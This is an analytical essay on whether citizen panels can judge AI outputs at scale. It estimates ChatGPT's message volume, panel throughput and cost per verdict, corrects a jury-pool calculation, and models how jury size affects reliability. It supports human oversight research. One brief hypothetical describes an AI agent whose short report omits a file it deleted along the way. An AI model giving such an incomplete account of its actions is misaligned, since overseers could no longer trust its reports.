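# How many AI outputs citizen panels can judge, and at what cost

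## What citizen panels are and how much AI systems produce

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and then decide. Organisers pick the members by lottery so that the group resembles a whole population. Governments have used such panels on electoral law, hospital sites and city budgets. Some proposals for aligning AI would have panels judge whether what an AI system wrote or did was acceptable. The main difficulty is volume, because a panel gets through tens or hundreds of cases in a few days, while a popular AI assistant answers billions of messages a day.

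### How a panel works

Ned Crosby designed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. The Jefferson Center, which developed the method with him, usually seats 12 to 24 people on its juries. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies), Česnulaitytė sorts 289 cases into 12 models. Across the models, average size ranges from 15 to 346 members, and meetings take from one day to almost 19 days. The most frequently recorded model, the citizens' jury or panel, averages 34 members.

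The lottery often has two stages. Organisers first post letters to a random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 people. They then draw the panel at random from those who reply that they are willing to serve, within quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. The quotas matter because people who reply differ from people who don't. But they correct only for the traits that organisers count, which don't include how much a person likes spending weekends in meetings. On a panel of 34, each seat also represents about 3% of the population, so a smaller minority may have no seat.

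Panel members begin with a learning phase, in which they hear from and question experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue. They can often ask for more speakers if they think something is missing. They then discuss the issue with the help of trained, impartial facilitators, who keep two or three people from dominating. Finally, the members vote, and the majority usually decides. In citizens' assemblies, the longest form of panel, members who lose the vote can often explain their view in a minority report.

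Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 worked at a roughly typical pace for a citizens' assembly. Its 100 members considered five issues in about two years, including abortion and climate change, and the government called a referendum on abortion based on their recommendations.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. They cite research suggesting that panels reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations. Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes these assemblies, so the favourable findings call for more caution. The researchers also describe the processes as resource-intensive, slow and hard to scale, and these criticisms are more credible because they come from supporters.

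### Why ask a panel about AI

Citizen panels judge outputs, each of which is one reply or action of an AI system, seen with the request that led to it. Many outputs do not need a panel, since a test can show whether a program runs and a translator can check whether a translation matches the original. Other outputs are harder to judge. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how to read a fifteen-year-old's private messages. The system could explain how, explain how and add a word about trust, or refuse. Technical knowledge alone does not settle which of these is acceptable, because the answer depends on how to weigh the child's privacy against the parent's worry, and sensible people disagree about that.

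At present, the developer mostly makes that decision. Its staff know the system better than anyone else, but they don't represent the public, and their employer has a financial stake in the answer. An opinion poll reaches a cross-section of the public, but respondents often haven't thought about the question before, and nobody gives them the other side's best argument before they answer. A citizen panel brings together a cross-section of the public and informs them before they judge.

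Enthusiasts tend to overlook that, after days of briefings, panel members are no longer typical of the people they represent. Their verdict is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time, and the actual public may disagree. A developer that wants to know which replies users find offensive should run a poll. A panel is better suited to finding out what people would accept after hearing the case for and against.

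Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) made an early and very ambitious version of the argument in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want powerful systems, including AI, to follow the "will of humanity". Drawing on Thomas Hobbes, who defined will as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts, they define an individual's will as that person's final, deliberate judgments across all possible futures. Humanity's will is the collection of everyone's individual wills, which they represent as a matrix with one row per person. Turning that matrix into a single decision requires a rule for combining the rows, called an aggregation function, and they decline to say which function is right.

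A citizen panel samples a few dozen people, gives them the means to reach a deliberate judgment, and combines their judgments by majority vote. Each step is clearly defined, though open to dispute.

Sampling the matrix also requires deciding whose rows to include. Konya and colleagues suggest that a system should answer to the people it affects, and to all of humanity only if it affects everyone. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, comes close to affecting everyone. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that some 330 million of its daily prompts in mid-2025, or about 13%, came from the United States. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of its active users now mainly use a language other than English. Even a well-balanced panel of Americans would therefore be drawn from the wrong population for most of what ChatGPT writes.

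Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies do more than produce decisions, because taking part teaches people to reason and listen together. They direct this point at organisers who automate too much of the discussion, but it is also another objection, with some force, to having panels judge AI outputs all day. A group that works through chatbot replies from nine to five may deliver good verdicts but get little of that benefit, and a tired group may stop really deliberating.

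### Verdicts, failure rates and rules

How badly a panel falls short depends on its task. A panel could do at least three things: judge one output, estimate how often the system fails, or produce a general rule.

A verdict is the collective decision of a panel, or of one group within it, on a single output. One person's judgment without group discussion is a rating, which is much cheaper. Panels cannot give a verdict on every output. ChatGPT received roughly 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, so a panel that reached 300 verdicts would cover about a hundredth of a second of its traffic. A panel working a thousand times faster would cover about ten seconds.

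The failure rate is the share of all outputs that the panel would find unacceptable if it could see them all. Here the outlook is far better, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of what it comes from. Take $n$ outputs at random and let $p$ be the share that the panel rejects. The 95% margin of error is then roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

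The formula for the margin of error leaves out the total number of outputs, because the correction for it is negligible when the sample is a few hundred out of billions. If the panel rejects 15 of its 300 outputs, the estimated rejection rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points, whether the system produced a million replies or a trillion.

The total number of outputs hardly matters when failures are common, but it matters when they are rare, because a failure rate too low for a panel to detect can still mean many failures a day. If the panel finds nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen outputs, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which on 2.5 billion replies a day could mean up to about 25 million failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies would still happen 25,000 times a day, and a random sample of 300 would have about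 a 0.3% chance of containing even one.

A general rule at first seems better still, because one decision can cover any number of conversations. For example, a panel might decide that a reply to somebody who describes chest pain must begin by telling them to seek emergency care, and that rule would apply to every such conversation from then on. Panels also have long experience with this sort of work. Most of the models in Česnulaitytė's survey end in collective recommendations, and verdicts on a stream of individual cases are rare. The closest example in the survey is the City Observatory, a Spanish body of 49 members with a mandate to evaluate citizens' proposals and suggest some for referendums.

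Rules let a panel cover more outputs than it could judge one by one, but someone, or more likely another AI system, has to interpret them in cases the members never saw. For example, it's unclear whether the chest-pain rule covers a novelist who asks how a character's heart attack would feel, though the members surely have a view. To find out how often applying a rule gives a different verdict from the members' own, the members have to judge individual outputs, so a panel that writes rules still needs to judge some cases.

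### How much there is to judge

The best public figure for daily volume is now well over a year old. In July 2025 the news site Axios reported that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the same period using a representative sample of conversations. Each prompt normally gets one reply, so the number of prompts roughly matches the number of outputs. If a person needed half a minute to read a prompt and its reply, reading one day's traffic once would take about 21 million hours, or a working day for 2.6 million people, not counting any time for discussion.

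Use has grown since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. In late February 2026 it had 900 million, according to CTV News. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the number at more than 1 billion. On 2 November, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and 1.5 billion generated images a week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

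OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's regular usage statistics, breaks messages down by topic and type of user but gives no newer daily total. In mid-2025, weekly users sent an average of about 3.6 messages a day each. As a rough estimate, 1.2 billion users at the same rate would send a little over 4 billion a day. The rate has probably changed since then. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which raises the total, but the 200 million users who joined in the two months before November are still near the start, which lowers it. Four billion is a reasonable working number, and the argument would be the same at three or six billion.

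ChatGPT is also only one system. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users.

*What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University (UNU) summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, lists practical guidance as the largest category, at around 29% of messages. Another 24% seek information and 24% concern writing, where two-thirds of the requests are to edit, criticise or translate the user's own text. Relationships and personal reflection, where one would expect values to matter most, make up only 1.9%, but that is still nearly 48 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

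To protect privacy, no human read the messages in the study. AI models classified them after software had removed personal details. Panel members, however, have to read what people wrote to an AI system, and UNU's list of topics suggests that some of it will be intimate.

Counting messages treats every output as the same size, but outputs increasingly differ in size. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps, such as opening files, running programs or sending emails. Its user may write one request and get one short report back, which counts as one output. A panel that read only the report would miss a file the agent had deleted along the way. To judge the agent's conduct, the panel needs to read the record of its steps. At an ordinary reading speed, a record of 100,000 words takes about seven hours, so a panel of twelve would spend more than 80 person-hours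 (a person-hour is one member working for one hour) reading it before the discussion starts.

The usual statistics mostly miss this work. OpenAI's figures cover individual ChatGPT accounts and leave out enterprise use and Codex, its coding agent. Google's figures give some idea of the volume. Its interfaces for software developers handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, Rijo reports. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, each equal to about three-quarters of an English word. One person would need around 1.7 million hours to read one minute of that traffic. Much of it is presumably text that customers feed in, or routine data processing that nobody would put before a panel, so the total is a poor guide to how many verdicts anyone would want.

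### Three limits

Panels face three limits in judging output on this scale. First, a panel can reach only so many verdicts, so it cannot judge every output, and a small random sample will usually miss rare failures. Second, each verdict takes person-hours and money. This matters most for estimating failure rates, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many verdicts. Third, panels are slow. A user reads a reply within seconds and may act on it the same day, long before any panel could meet. Developers also replace their models every few weeks or months, so a careful finding may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses.

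## What one panel can judge in a few days, and what each verdict costs

The number of verdicts a panel can reach depends on how long it meets, how much of that time goes on learning, how many groups it splits into, and how long each group spends on an output:

$$V = \frac{(T - L)\times g}{h}$$

Here $V$ is the number of verdicts, $T$ is the panel's total meeting hours, $L$ is the hours it spends on learning and reporting, $g$ is the number of groups judging different outputs at the same time, and $h$ is the hours a group needs for one verdict. Organisers keep good records of meeting time but have very little data on the time per verdict, because panels have rarely judged one case after another.

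### How much time a panel has

In the OECD's 2020 data, Česnulaitytė found that citizens' juries met for an average of 4.1 days, spread over five weeks. Citizens' assemblies averaged 90 members and 18.8 days, spread over 47 weeks, but there were only six. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, uses the 2023 edition of the same database. It counts 89 assemblies, averaging 85 members and nine days, and 231 juries, averaging 46 members and five days. Part of the change is probably due to labelling, since Česnulaitytė counted five processes as juries although they were called assemblies.

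Converting days into hours requires an assumption about how long a panel works each day. *Frequently asked questions*, by Involve, a British charity that runs citizen panels, describes a typical local assembly with about 50 members and 32 hours of learning, discussion and decision-making. The sample timeline has two weekends of meetings, which works out to eight hours a day. That is a long time for anyone to concentrate, so estimates that use this figure are on the high side.

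The meetings are also the shortest part of the process. In another chapter of the OECD's report, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that organisers prepared for at least 12 weeks before the first meeting in 48% of the 98 cases with data, and for at least five weeks in nearly all of them. Recruitment by two-stage lottery takes three to eight weeks, but can run at the same time. Most processes last six to seven months from beginning to end. A second panel on the same AI system could reuse much of the briefing material, but its organisers would still have to send out the letters and wait for replies.

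The OECD's averages don't separate learning from deciding, so $L$ has to be a guess. Experts attended the meetings in 79% of the processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on learning, and a handbook they cite recommends a briefing kit of 50 to 200 pages for a jury. A panel that judges AI outputs could probably spend less time reading and more on practice cases. But chatbots get questions on many subjects, and members judging replies on medication, tenancy law and eating disorders would have to learn about each subject. Reporting should be quick, since a list of verdicts needs little drafting.

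The time per verdict is the least well supported of these numbers. Ordinary panels spend days on a single question, and organisers choose questions that deserve that time. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint a checklist of which issues suit public deliberation, taken from Julie Pratt's guide for the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation. The checklist excludes, among others, issues that need only a yes or a no and issues that need an immediate response. Judging an AI output fits both exclusions, because the verdict is a yes or a no and a developer would want it immediately. Decades of experience with panels therefore provide little evidence on whether a group needs five minutes or an hour to judge an output.

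The voting rule also affects how many outputs a panel can judge. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė mention a common rule of thumb that about 80% of members should be able to live with a recommendation. If a verdict needed that much agreement, groups would spend longer on hard outputs and would sometimes reach no verdict. A simple majority always gives a verdict when the number of voters is odd, and is the easier rule for a panel with a long list of outputs.

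### Fifty people for 32 hours

Suppose a panel has Involve's 50 members and 32 hours, spends half its time judging, and takes 20 minutes per output. The last two figures are guesses. If the members judge as one group, they reach 48 verdicts. If they split into five groups of ten that each judge different outputs, they reach 240.

If 50 people share 20 minutes equally, each has at most 24 seconds to speak, so in practice a few would speak and the rest would only vote. In a group of ten, each member has up to two minutes, which is still tight but lets members respond to each other. Splitting the panel therefore improves the discussion and increases the number of outputs it can judge. However, ten people resemble the public less closely than 50 do, and a different ten might have reached a different verdict.

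A verdict takes the full panel about 17 person-hours and a group of ten about 3.3 person-hours. Both figures double if they include the time spent learning beforehand.

Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 members, depending on the size of the group, the hours, the share of meetings held online and the amount of publicity and follow-up. At £150,000, each verdict in the example costs £3,125 if the full panel judges together and £625 if it splits into groups of ten. If £750,000 bought 250 members for the same 32 hours, 25 groups would reach 1,200 verdicts. The larger panel would judge more outputs, but each verdict would still cost £625.

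A smaller panel doesn't obviously lower the cost per verdict either. According to Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?*, a jury of about 12 to 30 people meeting for two to seven days costs between £60,000 and £200,000. Twelve people who met for two days and spent half that time judging would reach 24 verdicts, at £2,500 each. Thirty people working in three groups over seven days would reach 252, at about £794 each.

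We can apply the same assumptions to the OECD averages, with one group for every ten members. The 2020 prices come from Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, and the 2023 prices from the Institute for Government.

| Average panel | Members | Days | Groups | Verdicts | Price | Price per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, 2020 data | 34 | 4.1 | 3 | 147 | €66,579 | €453 |
| Jury, 2023 data | 46 | 5 | 4 | 240 | £83,932 | £350 |
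| Assembly, 2023 data | 85 | 9 | 8 | 864 | £758,094 | £877 |
| Assembly, 2020 data | 90 | 18.8 | 9 | 2,025 | €1,822,775 | €900 |

These figures are rough because only some organisers reported their costs (72 of the 289 cases in 2020), so the average price and the average size describe different sets of panels. Assemblies cost about twice as much per verdict as juries in the 2020 data and about two and a half times as much in the 2023 data, even though they meet for longer and could spread their start-up costs over more verdicts. One reason is that a national assembly pays for trains and hotels. The assumption that half the time goes on learning also makes verdicts from long panels look more expensive. If the 18.8-day assembly stopped learning after 16 hours and judged for the rest, it would reach about 3,600 verdicts at roughly €500 each, close to the price for a jury.

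The guess of 20 minutes per output matters more than any of this. In the £150,000 example with five groups, five minutes per output would give 960 verdicts at £156 each, and an hour per output would give 80 at £1,875 each. If the outputs were 100,000-word records of an AI agent's work, and each took seven hours to read and one to discuss, each group would finish two in the whole process, and the panel's ten verdicts would cost £15,000 each.

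ChatGPT produced 2.5 billion outputs each day in mid-2025, so 240 verdicts would cover about one in 10 million of a day's outputs. Judging them all this way would take more than 10 million panels, with about 520 million members in total, each giving up two weekends. Nobody has proposed doing this, but it gives an idea of the gap that any method would have to narrow.

### What the money pays for

A price per verdict is misleading if most of the money goes on things that don't depend on the number of verdicts. The Citizens in Power's *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator*, a blank budget sheet for organisers, has separate columns for people's time per day, other costs per session and one-off costs. Involve's budget for its 50-person local assembly has enough detail to allow a similar split:

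| Item | Cost | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and design | £15,000–£25,000 | Nothing (fixed) |
| Recruitment and members' travel | £5,000–£15,000 | Mostly fixed |
| Reporting and contact with members | £3,000–£6,000 | Mostly fixed |
| Expenses of experts and advisers | £500–£1,500 | Mostly fixed |
| Facilitators and support staff at meetings | £20,000–£30,000 | Days |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | Days |
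| Gifts to members, at £75 a day each | £15,000 | Days |

Involve puts recruitment, travel and gifts on one line of £20,000 to £30,000. The table takes the gifts out of that line, assuming four meeting days. The total is £66,000 to £107,500, well below £150,000, the bottom of Involve's general price range. The itemised budget has no line for publicity, evaluation or the public body's own staff time, which may explain part of the difference. CfGS, a British charity that advises councils on governance, reports a cost of around £100,000 for a full local assembly, so the smaller figure is plausible.

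On this budget, the fixed items come to between £23,500 and £47,500, and each meeting day adds between £10,600 and £15,000. But the panel must also learn for two days before it reaches its first verdict, and those days cost as much as any others. If $F$ is everything spent before judging starts, together with the final reporting, and $c$ is the cost of judging one more output, then

$$\text{cost per verdict} = \frac{F}{V} + c$$

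With these numbers, $F$ is between about £45,000 and £78,000. Five groups give 120 verdicts in a day, so $c$ is between £89 and £125. Over 240 verdicts, the average cost per verdict is between £275 and £448, of which roughly 70% is start-up cost.

If the true failure rate is about 5%, a random sample of 240 verdicts estimates it with a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. A developer who wanted to halve that margin would need 960 verdicts, or 720 more. Getting them from three more panels would cost between £198,000 and £323,000. Keeping the first panel for six more days of judging would cost between £64,000 and £90,000, if the members agreed to stay and were still paying attention. Česnulaitytė likewise expects one-off panels to cost more each than panels that are part of a permanent institution.

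But the average cost per verdict can't fall below $c$, however long the panel sits. At £89 per verdict, judging one day of ChatGPT's outputs would cost more than £220 billion, even if all the panels were already recruited and trained.

The Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023) itemises the £1.97 million cost of Scotland's Climate Assembly. The secretariat was the largest item, at £894,000 or 45% of the total. Contracts and grants, which covered recruitment, facilitation, media work and several other services, came to £614,000, and research to £200,000. Gifts, travel and subsistence for the members and conveners came to £179,000, about 9%. The total leaves out the time of existing civil servants who helped, because the government did not record their hours. Scotland's earlier general assembly cost £938,000, against a budget of £1.37 million.

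The Irish accounts also show that staff are a large expense. In a written answer in Ireland's parliament, the prime minister gave the costs of five assemblies (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3*, 2025). Staff pay made up between 32% and 51% of the total for the three whose costs fell on a single department. The 2016–2018 assembly spent €544,000 on conference facilities, catering and accommodation, more than twice what it spent on recruitment, facilitation and note-taking together (Oireachtas, 2022). The most recent of the five, on drug use, met six times (Mc Donagh, *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*) and cost €1.64 million, or about €274,000 per meeting.

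An organiser who only wants verdicts could drop some of this. Judging chatbot replies needs no live broadcast, and groups could meet online or in their own towns. But low budgets often leave out unpaid work. *Dollars for Democracy* (2025), the think tank New America's account of a panel discussion on funding, describes an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, on which the city spent $150,000. Its real value was closer to half a million dollars, including private money, help from other non-profits and unpaid staff time. An assembly in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000 for five weekends. Boulder, also in Colorado, trained its own staff and worked with universities to save money, and counts its payments of $1,000 to each member among its largest costs.

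Cutting members' payments would be a poor way to save money. Involve's budget gives them £75 for an eight-hour day, or about £9.40 an hour, which is less than the British minimum wage for adults. A gift of that size may be fine for two weekends of civic duty, but people who judged outputs every week would have a fair claim to wages. Doubling the payment would add £15,000 to the total, or about £63 per verdict. It might also improve the panel, since Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite evidence that payment draws in young people and people on low incomes, who otherwise tend to stay away. In their data, 43% of processes paid members nothing.

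### A pool large enough to hear every dispute

A different approach is to keep a large number of people on call and summon a few of them whenever someone objects to an output. Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, calculated how many people that would take. In their proposal for dealing with misinformation on social networks, a person who posts a factual claim can stake money on its truth, and anyone who thinks it false can stake the same amount against it. A jury decides, and the loser's stake goes to the winner, the jurors and the system's running costs. Jurors need a good reputation in the system to keep getting picked, so they are not a cross-section of the public, but the calculation would be the same for people chosen by lottery.

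Let $\lambda$ be the number of disputes that arrive per unit of time, $n$ the number of jurors on each case, $h$ the hours each juror spends on a case, and $a$ the hours each juror gives per unit of time. Each dispute uses $nh$ juror-hours, so the disputes together demand $\lambda nh$. Dividing by what one juror supplies gives the smallest pool that can keep up:

$$N = \frac{\lambda n h}{a}$$

Barbosa and colleagues apply the formula to four platforms, assuming that users challenge 0.1% to 0.5% of posts. For Facebook, with 4 billion posts a day, they get pools of 2.6 million to 4.4 million people. They describe the pools for the largest networks as well below a tenth of a percent of daily users, and conclude that "jury throughput is not a fundamental bottleneck".

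Their formula is right, but their table mixes units. They count disputes per hour but jurors' time per day, so every pool is 24 times too small. In their smallest example, a community has four disputes an hour, or 96 a day. With 21 jurors spending half an hour on each, those disputes take 1,008 juror-hours a day. The table gives this community a pool of 22 people, each of whom would have to serve for nearly 46 hours a day.

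In the quick version, 21 jurors work two hours a day and spend half an hour on each case. In the standard version, 31 jurors work four hours a day and spend an hour on each case. In the thorough version, 35 jurors work eight hours a day and spend two hours on each case. The original pool for each version appears below, followed by the corrected one.

| Platform | Disputes per hour | Quick | Standard | Thorough |
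|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | 4 | 22 → 528 | 33 → 792 | 37 → 888 |
| Reddit | 108 | 569 → 13,700 | 840 → 20,200 | 948 → 22,800 |
| Twitter/X | 104,000 | 547,000 → 13.1 million | 807,000 → 19.4 million | 911,000 → 21.9 million |
| Facebook | 500,000 | 2.6 million → 63 million | 3.9 million → 93 million | 4.4 million → 105 million |

Facebook would need more than 63 billion daily users for 63 million people to be less than a tenth of a percent of them. The thorough version would need 105 million full-time jurors. Reddit's corrected pools still look feasible, so the correction doesn't rule out the idea for every platform.

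The pool also needs to be larger than $N$. Barbosa and colleagues argue that the queue of waiting cases stays finite as long as the pool is at least $N$, but at exactly $N$ the jurors' hours only just equal the hours that the disputes demand. Because disputes arrive irregularly, some juror time goes unused in quiet hours, and the jurors have no spare time to clear the backlog from busy ones. The average wait then grows without limit. If the organisers planned to use 80% of the available hours, Facebook's quick pool would rise from 63 million to about 79 million. A very large pool could run closer to its limit, because random fluctuations partly cancel out, but it would still have to cope with elections and other events that set off disputes everywhere at once. The formula also leaves out the people who, under the proposal, grade the jurors' written assessments.

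Barbosa and colleagues chose large juries mainly to stop dishonest jurors from fixing a verdict, but their own calculations suggest that smaller ones could do this. If 10% of the pool were secretly working together, they would have a majority on a jury of 11 only about 0.03% of the time. Juries of 11 would cut Facebook's quick pool from 63 million to 33 million. However, these calculations don't show whether two honest juries of 11 would reach the same verdict.

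If an AI assistant produces 2.5 billion outputs a day and people contest 0.1% of them, there are 2.5 million disputes a day. That rate is the bottom of the range that Barbosa and colleagues use for social networks, and the true rate for an assistant could be quite different. Challengers in their system risk losing money, whereas a free complaint button would lead to many more objections. With 12 jurors and 20 minutes per case, each dispute takes four juror-hours, so 2.5 million disputes take 10 million hours. If each juror gives one hour a day, the pool needs 10 million people, or 12.5 million with the same slack as before. At 4 billion outputs a day, it needs 16 million before any slack.

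An hour every day, weekends and holidays included, is also far more than panel members normally give. Members of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė surveyed served 3.7 days on average. If jurors served for only that long, the assistant would need about 123 million of them a year. Paying them at Involve's rate of £75 for eight hours would cost about £94 million a day, or £34 billion a year, not counting recruitment, training or facilitators.

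Barbosa and colleagues describe throughput as a matter of tuning the jury size, the time per case and the hours each juror gives. Those changes aren't enough for the assistant. Even if six jurors spent only ten minutes each on a case, it would still need a pool of 2.5 million people, and the jurors would have little time to deliberate. Reducing the number of disputes that juries hear would help far more. A pool of 10,000 people who each gave an hour a day could hear 2,500 cases a day at four juror-hours each, or one output in a million. That pool would be large for a citizen panel but not absurd, and 999 of every 1,000 contested outputs would have to be turned away before a jury saw them.

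## How many people should judge each output

With smaller juries, the same number of people can judge more outputs, but each verdict depends more on who happens to be picked in the lottery. Suppose 60% of the public would condemn an output after the same preparation as the jury. Two juries of 11 would then reach the same verdict only about 63% of the time, and in one pair in 16, both juries would side with the public's minority.

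### Group size and reliability

Let $q$ be the share of the public that would condemn an output. If $n$ randomly chosen people vote independently, and $n$ is odd, the chance that a majority of them condemns it is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ of the $n$ people condemn the output. For four group sizes, the formula gives:

| Share of the public that would condemn | 3 people | 9 people | 25 people | 49 people |
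|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% | over 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Panel size hardly matters when nearly everybody sees the output the same way. If 90% of the public would reject a reply, a panel of three will reach the same verdict 97% of the time. If 60% would reject it, going from nine people to 49 cuts the risk of a wrong verdict from 27% to 8%. To be right 95% of the time, a panel needs about 65 people if the public splits 60–40, about 270 if it splits 55–45, and about 1,700 if it splits 52–48. No ordinary panel has 1,700 members, but a wrong verdict matters little when the split is that close, because either verdict would disappoint about half the public.

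The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about such majorities in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The theorem assumes that one answer is correct, which is doubtful for a question like whether a chatbot should help a parent read a teenager's messages. For a panel, however, "correct" only has to mean what most of the public would decide after the same preparation. A randomly chosen person then votes correctly more than half the time by definition, but it is harder to ensure that panelists judge independently.

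### Shared influences and discussion

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The encyclopedia entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even heat or noise among the common causes that push votes in one direction. On a citizen panel, the obvious one is the briefing. Suppose a slanted briefing leads 60% of its readers to the opposite of the verdict they would reach after a fair one. A panel of nine would then reach the wrong verdict 73% of the time, and a panel of 49 would do so 92% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth, depending on how strong the bias was.

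The encyclopedia entry therefore rejects the claim that a huge crowd is infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong. Deliberation and education matter again in their theorem, whereas in Condorcet's version adding voters is enough to approach infallibility. So a panel may benefit more from spending money on a fairer briefing than on extra members.

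Discussion adds the influence of members on each other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the votes of two people in the same group, beyond what the output itself explains. Then $n$ votes tell us about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, 50 people who discuss an output together count for about 8.5 independent voters. Five groups of ten that discuss the same output separately, and then pool their 50 votes, count for about 26. Both arrangements take the same number of person-hours, and the small groups give each member more time to speak. The advantage would be smaller if people conform more in a group of ten than in a group of 50, which is quite possible.

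The correlation isn't always harmful. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent how much of a medicine to give a toddler, and only one member of the group notices that it is the adult dose. Without discussion, the group accepts the reply by eight votes to one, but if the members talk first, they probably reject it unanimously, as the public would if somebody pointed out the dose.

Discussion can flip a panel's verdict without anybody learning anything. Suppose five members each score how bad a reply is from 0 to 10, and vote to reject it if their score is above 5. Their scores are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, so the panel accepts the reply by three votes to two. If discussion merely moves everyone to the average of 6, all five reject it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the two worried members had good reasons, which the final vote alone doesn't show.

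### Where the error in a failure rate comes from

A failure rate is an average over many outputs, so some of the mistakes on individual outputs cancel. The usual margin of error covers only the luck of which outputs the panel saw, and leaves out the luck of who sat on the panel. In the simplest case, people rate outputs alone and the organisers average all the ratings. The variance of the result then has three parts:

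$$\frac{\sigma_o^2}{n_o}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}$$

Here $n_o$ is the number of outputs, $n_p$ the number of people and $R$ the number of ratings. The first part comes from differences between outputs, since some offend many people and most offend few. The second comes from differences between people, since some are stricter than others. The rest comes from how a particular person reacts to a particular output, and from lapses of attention.

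Invented but plausible numbers show how the parts compare. Suppose the average person rejects 8% of outputs, rejection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between outputs and 5 points between people, and the panel's budget covers 12,000 ratings.

| Outputs | People per output | People in total | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50 | 50 | 2.9 points |
| 12,000 | 1 | 50 | 1.5 points |
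| 12,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.6 points |

Spreading the same number of ratings over more outputs roughly halves the error. After that, having only 50 people limits further improvement. Even if they rated a billion outputs, the margin would stay at about 1.4 points, because a panel that happens to be strict is strict about all of them. Only adding people can reduce that remaining error, but it also adds many hours of learning. If each member needs 16 hours of learning before the first rating, a panel of 500 needs 8,000 person-hours, compared with 800 for a panel of 50.

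*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this kind of limit with AI models as the judges, using 350,000 judgments of chatbots and similar systems. On MT-Bench, a popular set of test questions, two judges scoring 30 questions told the systems apart as reliably as one judge scoring 77. A single judge could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions. The effects may differ quite a bit in size for human judges, but the algebra is the same.

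Anand was comparing systems, so a judge's general strictness cancelled out, because a harsh judge is harsh to all of them. A judge's liking for particular systems did not cancel out, but it had so little effect when judges picked the better of two replies, instead of scoring each one, that one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so a panel using this method should see each pair in both orders. The method also can't give a failure rate, since the better of two replies may still be unacceptable.

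Research with human raters gives conflicting advice on how many people each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile even if that means rating fewer items. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

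Much of the conflict probably arises because the researchers wanted to know different things. One of Homan and colleagues' main measures compares a model's average score on each item with people's average, so it needs a reliable average for every item. To rank systems, researchers need only a reliable average for each system across all items. Likewise, a panel needs many people per output if each verdict must be reliable on its own, but few if only the overall rate matters.

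Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, add that researchers underestimate how many ratings they need when they ignore the fact that the same people rated many items. They took 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between a model and a deliberately worsened copy. When they accounted for who had rated what, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two of their measures. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. For checking a model against the most common label, the best number was still one rating per comment, compared with 40 per safety conversation. Panels that judge chatbots will probably need a number closer to 40.

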